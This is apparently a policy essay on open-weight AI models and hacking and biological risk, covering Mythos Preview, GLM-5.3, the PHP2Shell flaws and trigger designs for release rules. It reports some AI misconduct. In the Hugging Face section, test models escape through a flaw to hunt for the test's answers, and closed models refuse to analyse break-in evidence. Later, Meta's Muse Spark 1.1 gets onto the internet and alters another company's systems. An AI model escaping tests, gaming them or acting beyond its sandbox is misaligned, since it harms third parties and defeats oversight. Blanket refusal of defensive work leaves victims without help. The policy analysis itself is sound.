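Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Their head start over users of open models lasted just over four months. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, and said it would hold back the weights for two more weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

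Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) shows how an AI model helped defenders find flaws in the browser. One flaw, which fuzzers had missed for years, let a web page make the browser miscount by adding more rows to a table than a 16-bit field can record (65,535). Others would have let an attacker escape the sandbox, a sealed compartment in which the browser runs code from websites, although the attacker would first have needed another flaw to get into it. Fuzzers are notoriously poor at finding sandbox escapes too.

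Finding 10,000 flaws protects nobody until programmers fix them and users install the fixes. The fixes can help attackers, as they helped GLM-5.3 attack Firefox. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview studied 18 recent security fixes for Firefox and built eight working exploits. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish its source code. A defender who uses a head start to publish thousands of fixes therefore needs users to install them before attackers get a similar model.

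Anthropic also gave the head start only to organisations it had chosen. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because the weakest targets include schools, hospitals and small government agencies, many of which have nobody who could use such a model.

### Hugging Face and the models that refused

The July break-in at Hugging Face began as a safety test. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with their refusals turned down, and the models escaped through an unknown flaw to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's systems. Closed models refused to process evidence from the break-in, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

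Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, considers this overstated. The criticism is fair, because GLM-5.2 helped staff respond to a break-in but did not prevent it.

The case shows that defenders need a capable model whose refusals they control. A closed developer could meet that need by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their best models for security work. But a victim that has not registered cannot wait for approval during an attack. It may also be reluctant to send private records to an AI company, particularly if that company's models carried out the attack.

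Defenders do not always need the most dangerous open model. GLM-5.2 was good enough to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in, though it had failed to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. A government could hold back a stronger model without depriving Hugging Face of that help.

### PHP2Shell

Defenders faced a harder test in October, when the maintainers of PHP had to fix two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Security researchers called the pair of flaws PHP2Shell. One flaw appeared when a request used up its permitted memory while PHP was preparing data. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP could then leave the half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

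The maintainers had known about that flaw since an outside audit in 2024. Every possible fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down, and nobody had shown how to exploit the flaw, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled. In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits. They reported the flaws on 11 August, as Greig (2026) describes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits.

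The maintainers prepared the fixes in secret and gave them early to the biggest web hosts and distributors. Rumours appeared on social media two days before the release. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. The PHP Foundation says that Chainguard, a software distributor, then broke the agreement by publishing files that contained the fix, which any attacker could study. The maintainers had already brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

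Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Widespread attempts followed soon after the release, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). But the security company OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract hackers, traced the attempts it saw in roughly the first two days to only nine internet addresses (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

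The worst damage reported that month was limited but serious. Hackers linked to China attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government, according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026). The mass break-ins that many people feared had not happened by the end of October. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026) gives much of the credit to the early fixes for big hosts, and some to the luck that the flaws were difficult to exploit.

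Many servers remained exposed. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15%, used versions too old to receive official fixes. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

On 19 November, PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Another flaw had been public since 23 October (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026), so attackers had almost four weeks to study it before an official fix arrived. Whittaker points out that reports of flaws in PHP are rising while the number of people who can deal with them stays about the same.

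PHP2Shell is better evidence of how fast defenders can act than of how dangerous open models are, since the attackers may not have used one. But anyone could download GLM-5.3 for most of those 71 days. The maintainers had that long to prepare because researchers who wanted the flaws fixed had reported them. If a criminal had found the exploit first, the maintainers might have learned of it only after people were attacked.

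### Would an open Mythos have been harmless?

A few weeks before PHP2Shell, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. He added that warnings of unprecedented harm from current open models were predictions that events could disprove, and that they were on course to be wrong.

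Lambert became less comfortable with his argument in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by it but writes that he is nervous about it and is not a cybersecurity expert. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and he gives more credit to people who predicted instability but not disaster. He still stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal with GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit also has to get victims to visit the right web page.

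Lambert's comparison leaves out that defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for four months when GLM-5.3 appeared. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model on the same day, while all of those flaws were still open. A quiet September may therefore show that restricted access worked, so it does not refute the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning in April, quoted by Lambert, that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

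The quiet is still useful evidence about GLM-5.3 itself. An open model with strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards did not cause an immediate collapse in a world that had some time to prepare. Spies who break into systems may go unnoticed for much longer than a month, so a quiet year would be stronger evidence.

### How long defences take

Open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months in AISI's tests, and by six to seven in Barry's later estimate. A defence that takes longer than that to prepare will not be ready in time if work on it starts only when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability.

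Browser makers are among the fastest defenders. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but even that may be too slow. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn a published fix into an attack, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The model failed against Chrome after they had spent about $100,000 on computing, though they warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship, which would help without requiring anyone to work faster.

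Most organisations take much longer to fix flaws. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to deal with half of the serious flaws that attackers were already using. About 8% were still open after a year. A well-run organisation can be much faster. A 2021 order from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, usually gave federal departments two weeks to fix such flaws.

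If an average organisation handled the PHP fixes at Verizon's pace, half the work would be complete

71 + 55 = 126 days

after Calif's report, or slightly more than four months. Getting down to the last 8% would take about 14 months, by which time open models would probably have had the relevant ability for at least seven.

Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than 11 months later, which was extraordinarily fast. It took until late 2021 for half the world's population to receive a first dose.

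| Defence | Time needed | Ready within four months? | Ready within seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out a browser update | About a week | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing PHP2Shell after Calif's report | 71 days | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing it and completing half the installations | About 126 days | Just misses | Yes |
| Fixing it and completing all but 8% | About 14 months | No | No |
| Repairing DNA-screening software | 10 months | No | No |
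| Developing and authorising a COVID-19 vaccine | Almost 11 months | No | No |
| Giving half the world a first dose | Nearly two years | No | No |

The preparation time is therefore long enough to search important programs for flaws, write fixes, give them early to the largest hosts and send them to anything that updates automatically. It is too short to replace hundreds of thousands of old servers or to persuade every small hospital to patch. That work has to begin before any model has the ability, as Toner recommends.

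For biology, the comparison is even less favourable than the table shows. Vaccine developers usually need to know which virus they are targeting, and with a new virus they may find out only when people fall ill. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine research, wants to cut development to 100 days, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health services would have to deliver them. Masks and better ventilation work against many airborne viruses, so governments can prepare them without knowing which one will come. Since open models probably already give the kind of written help that worried AISI, governments have no reason to wait for another warning to start preparing.

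### Does broad access favour defenders?

"Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter from technology companies in July 2026, argued that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers already use. ComplexDiscovery reported that the letter had 77 signatories within four days, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

In Anthropic's reply, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years "in the best case". His company sells closed models, so he has an interest in the dispute, as the signatories do.

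The evidence from cybersecurity gives the letter some support. AI helped well-intentioned researchers find the PHP flaws before most attackers did, and Mythos Preview helped Mozilla. Both cases show that AI is useful for defence, but neither depended on open weights. Open weights were necessary in the Hugging Face case and for one result from the Firefox experiment. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on an unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, making similar attacks harder.

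Open models are also cheap enough for defenders who would never get into a programme like Glasswing. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, and cost roughly half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

But after finding a flaw, a defender must write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and get it installed everywhere, whereas an attacker needs only one system left unpatched. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are optimistic overall, acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Broad access to models probably helps Google and the biggest web hosts, which can act within days on what a model finds. A small town's water company may be worse off, because the same model can find flaws in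 its equipment that the company has no staff to fix.

The evidence for Amodei's view of biology is strong for defence but weak for attack. The COVID-19 vaccines show how long a defence takes even with vast funding and political support. But no experiment has shown that a model lets people make a pandemic virus quickly, and in the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with models completed the core work no more often than those without. Laboratory work still slows both attackers and vaccine developers. If AI or better equipment removed that obstacle for both, attackers would gain more, because one person can release a virus in one place, while a vaccine has to reach most of the world.

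Amodei wants pre-release tests to settle such questions. These tests can show how much a model would help an attacker, but not how fast a country could respond. Governments can find that out by timing drills in which they detect an outbreak, distribute masks and start making a vaccine.

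## Setting triggers for rules on open models

A trigger is a finding or threshold, fixed in advance, that brings a rule into force. Without one, officials can spend months arguing about what to do with the evidence from a drill or pre-release test. In January 2025, BIS left published weights out of its export controls because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The word "currently" leaves room for a change of policy, but the sentence doesn't specify a finding that would cause one.

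A government could act in response to harm done with released models, the results of testing a model before its release, or news that a closed model has reached a dangerous ability. A trigger based on harm can protect people only from later models. The other two triggers can prompt action while the dangerous weights are still private.

### Acting on harm

The technology companies behind the July 2026 open letter come closest to proposing that harm should trigger rules. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they oppose "premature restrictions" and write approvingly of "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

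Suppose a developer publishes a model on 1 January. A criminal gang starts using it in March, investigators trace the attacks to the model in July, and a rule holding back similar models takes effect in October. If the developer publishes a stronger model every four months, the May and September models will already be out, and the first model the rule can stop is the one due the following January. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. At that pace, four stronger models would be out before the rule took effect.

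False alarms are fairly rare with this design because the trigger requires that somebody has already been harmed. Officials might still blame the wrong model, or restrict a whole class of models over a fraud that would have happened without AI. Misses are the bigger danger, because investigators cannot trace most misuse of private copies and a rare catastrophe may come without smaller incidents before it. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, write that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

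### Acting on a test before release

In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Dario Amodei favors testing as the trigger and calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He welcomes industry proposals to apply such tests regardless of a model's country of origin and to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

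Kimi K3 launched as a service on 16 July. If a rule had given evaluators full access for 30 days from that date, they would have had until 15 August to test it. Moonshot would have had to keep the weights private if the result was above the threshold, and otherwise could have published them 19 days later than it did.

The threshold has to allow for chance. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Suppose officials consider a model acceptable if its long-run success rate is 2% and too dangerous if it is 20%. The table shows how often each of three possible triggers would misclassify such models.

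| The trigger fires after | Chance of stopping the acceptable model | Chance of missing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 attempts | 18% | 11% |
| At least 3 successes in 10 attempts | 0.1% | 68% |
| At least 4 successes in 50 attempts | 1.8% | 0.6% |

K3 would have set off the trigger in the top row but not the one below it. With ten attempts, officials can reduce one kind of error only by accepting much more of the other. Fifty attempts greatly reduce both. AISI estimated a cost of $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2. At that rate, fifty attempts would cost about $2,300, which is trivial compared with the consequences of either error.

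More attempts do not help if the evaluators chose the wrong task or failed to bring out what the model can do. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, warns that an open model that "clears a badly drawn line proliferates globally". A developer could also test one version and publish another. To address this, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model's training data, post-training, tools or release method.

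The framework also makes the decision less all-or-nothing by sorting models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model. They should limit a yellow one to a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers or use only as a service. They should suspend the release of a red one until it is re-evaluated. Özcan and colleagues likewise propose tiers, in which developers open a model further only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

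Tiers reduce the harm from a false alarm, since researchers can keep using a model that officials have wrongly held back. But the middle (yellow) tier is safe only if the weights don't leak, and Meta's LLaMA leaked within weeks of going to approved researchers. A yellow model that could do serious harm should therefore stay on the developer's servers, even when trusted people use it.

Z.ai and Concordia AI would also let the threshold for releasing a model change with society's defences, so a model whose hacking score is too high for release this year might be acceptable once the likely targets are better protected. This is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to dispute the threshold just before a release. A government could avoid such disputes by reviewing the threshold on fixed dates, such as every six months, and never while a model is awaiting a decision.

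### Acting on what closed models can do

A frontier trigger fires when any closed model reaches a listed ability. NTIA's 2024 plan to watch closed models for early warning was similar. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses a version of this trigger, basing the effort required of a developer on how its open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks.

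If a trigger for exploit-building had fired when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the government would have had about 20 weeks before Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. It could have used that time to bring in a rule it had already drafted, prepare the tests, and tell developers that any open model approaching Mythos Preview's scores would have to pass them.

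The rule has to be ready in advance because open models may catch up faster next time. Suppose the time an open model takes to catch up is equally likely to be anywhere between two and seven months, roughly the range of recent estimates. A rule that takes one month to bring in will always be in time, but one that takes three months will be late in 20% of cases, and one that takes six months will be late in 80%. Legislators rarely pass anything in three months, so they would need to pass the law beforehand and leave an agency to announce that the trigger has been met.

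This design will produce more false alarms than the others. Open models may take much longer than expected to catch up, or the ability may turn out to matter less than officials feared. These mistakes do little harm if the trigger only requires developers to test their models, but much more if it bans a class of releases.

A frontier trigger misses a danger when an open model is the first to show it, or when a company keeps a very capable closed model secret. Companies would therefore have to report worrying results from unreleased models too.

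The three designs work better together. A frontier trigger can set when tests for a particular ability become compulsory, and the test results can determine which models a developer may publish. Evidence of harm can then extend the rules to dangers that nobody had thought to test for. A government that relies on evidence of harm alone can act only after at least one harmful model has been released.

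### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3's launch made the question a public dispute. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies published their letter as reports spread that US officials were again considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Microsoft's copy now lists more than 200 organisations, including Amazon, which had not signed at first.

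The signatories acknowledge that release is permanent, writing that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that dependence on a few closed models is also risky because it creates single points of failure. They favor public funding for computing power, shared data and evaluation tools over new restrictions.

Amodei's reply that mandatory testing was close to a consensus is half right. The signatories also praise evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But they never say that a developer should withhold a model that fails, which is the main point in dispute. Defenders would still get a warning from a test that cannot stop a release, but the weights would not stay private.

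In August, Brookings raised the related objection that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. A rule that applies the same tests to both kinds can still hold back open models more often, because the developer of a closed model can add filters and close accounts. Such unequal treatment is fair when it results from that difference in control, but the rule would still put American developers of open models at a disadvantage if their foreign competitors faced no such rule.

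### What current rules do

Few existing rules use any of the three designs. The main laws in Europe and the United States apply to models based on how much computing power the developer used for training. Officials can establish that amount before release, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

| Rule | What brings it into force | Does it cover open weights? | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
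|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Yes | No approval needed, but the Commission can intervene |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yes | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The developer volunteers | Apparently not | No |
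| White House accord | The company signs | Depends on the signatory | No |
| China's draft export controls | The model contains a listed technology | Yes, unless already published | Probably, by refusing a licence |

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor an open model afterward.

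The computing threshold can miss capable models. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters in use at a time and by the number of word fragments in the training data. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

which is below the threshold. A model of that shape could still be very good at hacking, as GLM-5.3 showed when it overtook much larger models. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk anyway, but it has to notice the model first, ideally before publication. Its power to demand a recall comes too late for the copies.

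California's law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. A developer above it must publish a report on a new model by the time of release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information already available in similar form outside AI models. Developers therefore can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous open one, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

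New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was a kind of test trigger, although the bill didn't define a test. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

Federal policy is weaker. Under Executive Order 14409, companies can voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a model before release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that little is known about the review programme but that it apparently excludes open weights. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. He considers the programme voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse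 might face export controls.

If the exclusion is as MacCarthy describes, the government is reviewing models that their developers can still switch off but not those that nobody can recall. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, an outside testing company's configuration mistake let the model get onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would make little sense to examine the successor less carefully just because its weights would be public.

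American officials do test open models in other ways. According to CNAS (2026), CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open models by August and had found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. CAISI can warn people about such a model but cannot delay its release.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, so officials cannot use it to delay a release, and it does not bind developers that have not signed.

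China's approach is almost the reverse of the American review, which apparently covers hosted services but not published weights. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

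The Chinese draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. The exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot control a file that is already available worldwide. However, ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, which suggests that officials want to know about new open releases in advance.

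The draft's stated aims include preventing misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. That ability could become a trigger for the rules if officials define it and test for it before approving a release. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final list will show how much officials intend to restrict. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October article by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open models.

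An earlier sign of such a turn came in July, when the commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai ways to limit overseas access to the most advanced models, including even barring their public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect three tiers: free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

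### When the developer is in another country

The hardest objection to answer for all these designs is that one country's trigger does not bind another country's developers. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models, and all four are Chinese. An American rule could stop Meta from publishing a model, but Moonshot could still publish a similar one a week later. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily.

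A restriction may also lead customers to switch to foreign suppliers. Lawfare reported that after the United States shut off Fable 5, the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Other governments can reasonably worry about depending on a service that the US government might shut off in an evening.

The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. There, r was the chance that a rival would publish an equivalent model during a six-month delay. Suppose five capable developers are outside the rule and each has a 20% chance of doing so. Then

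r = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

and the delay is worthwhile only if testers catch at least 64% of dangers. If an agreement between governments left just one such developer outside, r would fall to 0.2, and testers would need to catch only 26%. A trigger does not have to bind everyone to be useful, but it does have to bind most of the few companies that could publish an equivalent model.

MacCarthy thinks national law can do more than its critics expect. People usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of those companies are subject to American law. He compares the argument that only criminals would have banned models to the same argument about guns, and notes that many countries have banned guns successfully. The comparison is weak in one respect, because model weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free.

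MacCarthy's better suggestion is to use the American market as leverage. If the United States admitted only models that had passed its tests, Moonshot and Z.ai would have a commercial reason to submit theirs before release. He argues that Washington has given up this leverage by exempting open models from review. The condition would work on companies that want American customers, but less well on a developer that publishes its weights for prestige or because its government told it to.

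The most promising reply is that China has its own reasons to hold back dangerous models. Malicious software written with a Chinese model can attack Chinese hospitals, and borders would not stop a virus. Amodei says that testing must be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board", and thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the Shanghai AI conference, judges that proposals about misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry have better prospects in China than those about losing control of AI.

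In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They could first agree on a short list of model abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pandemic virus, and a common test for each. Each government would then test its own developers' models, which would require much less trust than letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory.

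Such an agreement would be fragile. Chinese laboratory leaders told the Asia Society's visitors they had felt no government pressure to close their models, though the visitors doubted this would last. Each side would suspect the other of using safety as an excuse to slow its rivals, and a laboratory in a third country could still release an open model. As open models get cheaper to train, more countries would have to join.

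Hedlin argues that the United States should build its own safer open models instead of leaving the field to China. Good American models would attract lawful users and let their developers set an example in testing and data filtering, but they would not stop a criminal from choosing the most dangerous model available.

A government can also use a trigger to start defensive measures, without anyone else's agreement. When a closed model reaches a listed ability, the law could release money for hospitals and water companies to repair their systems, or require DNA suppliers to update their screening within a month. These measures would help whether an open model with the same ability came from Beijing, Paris or California.
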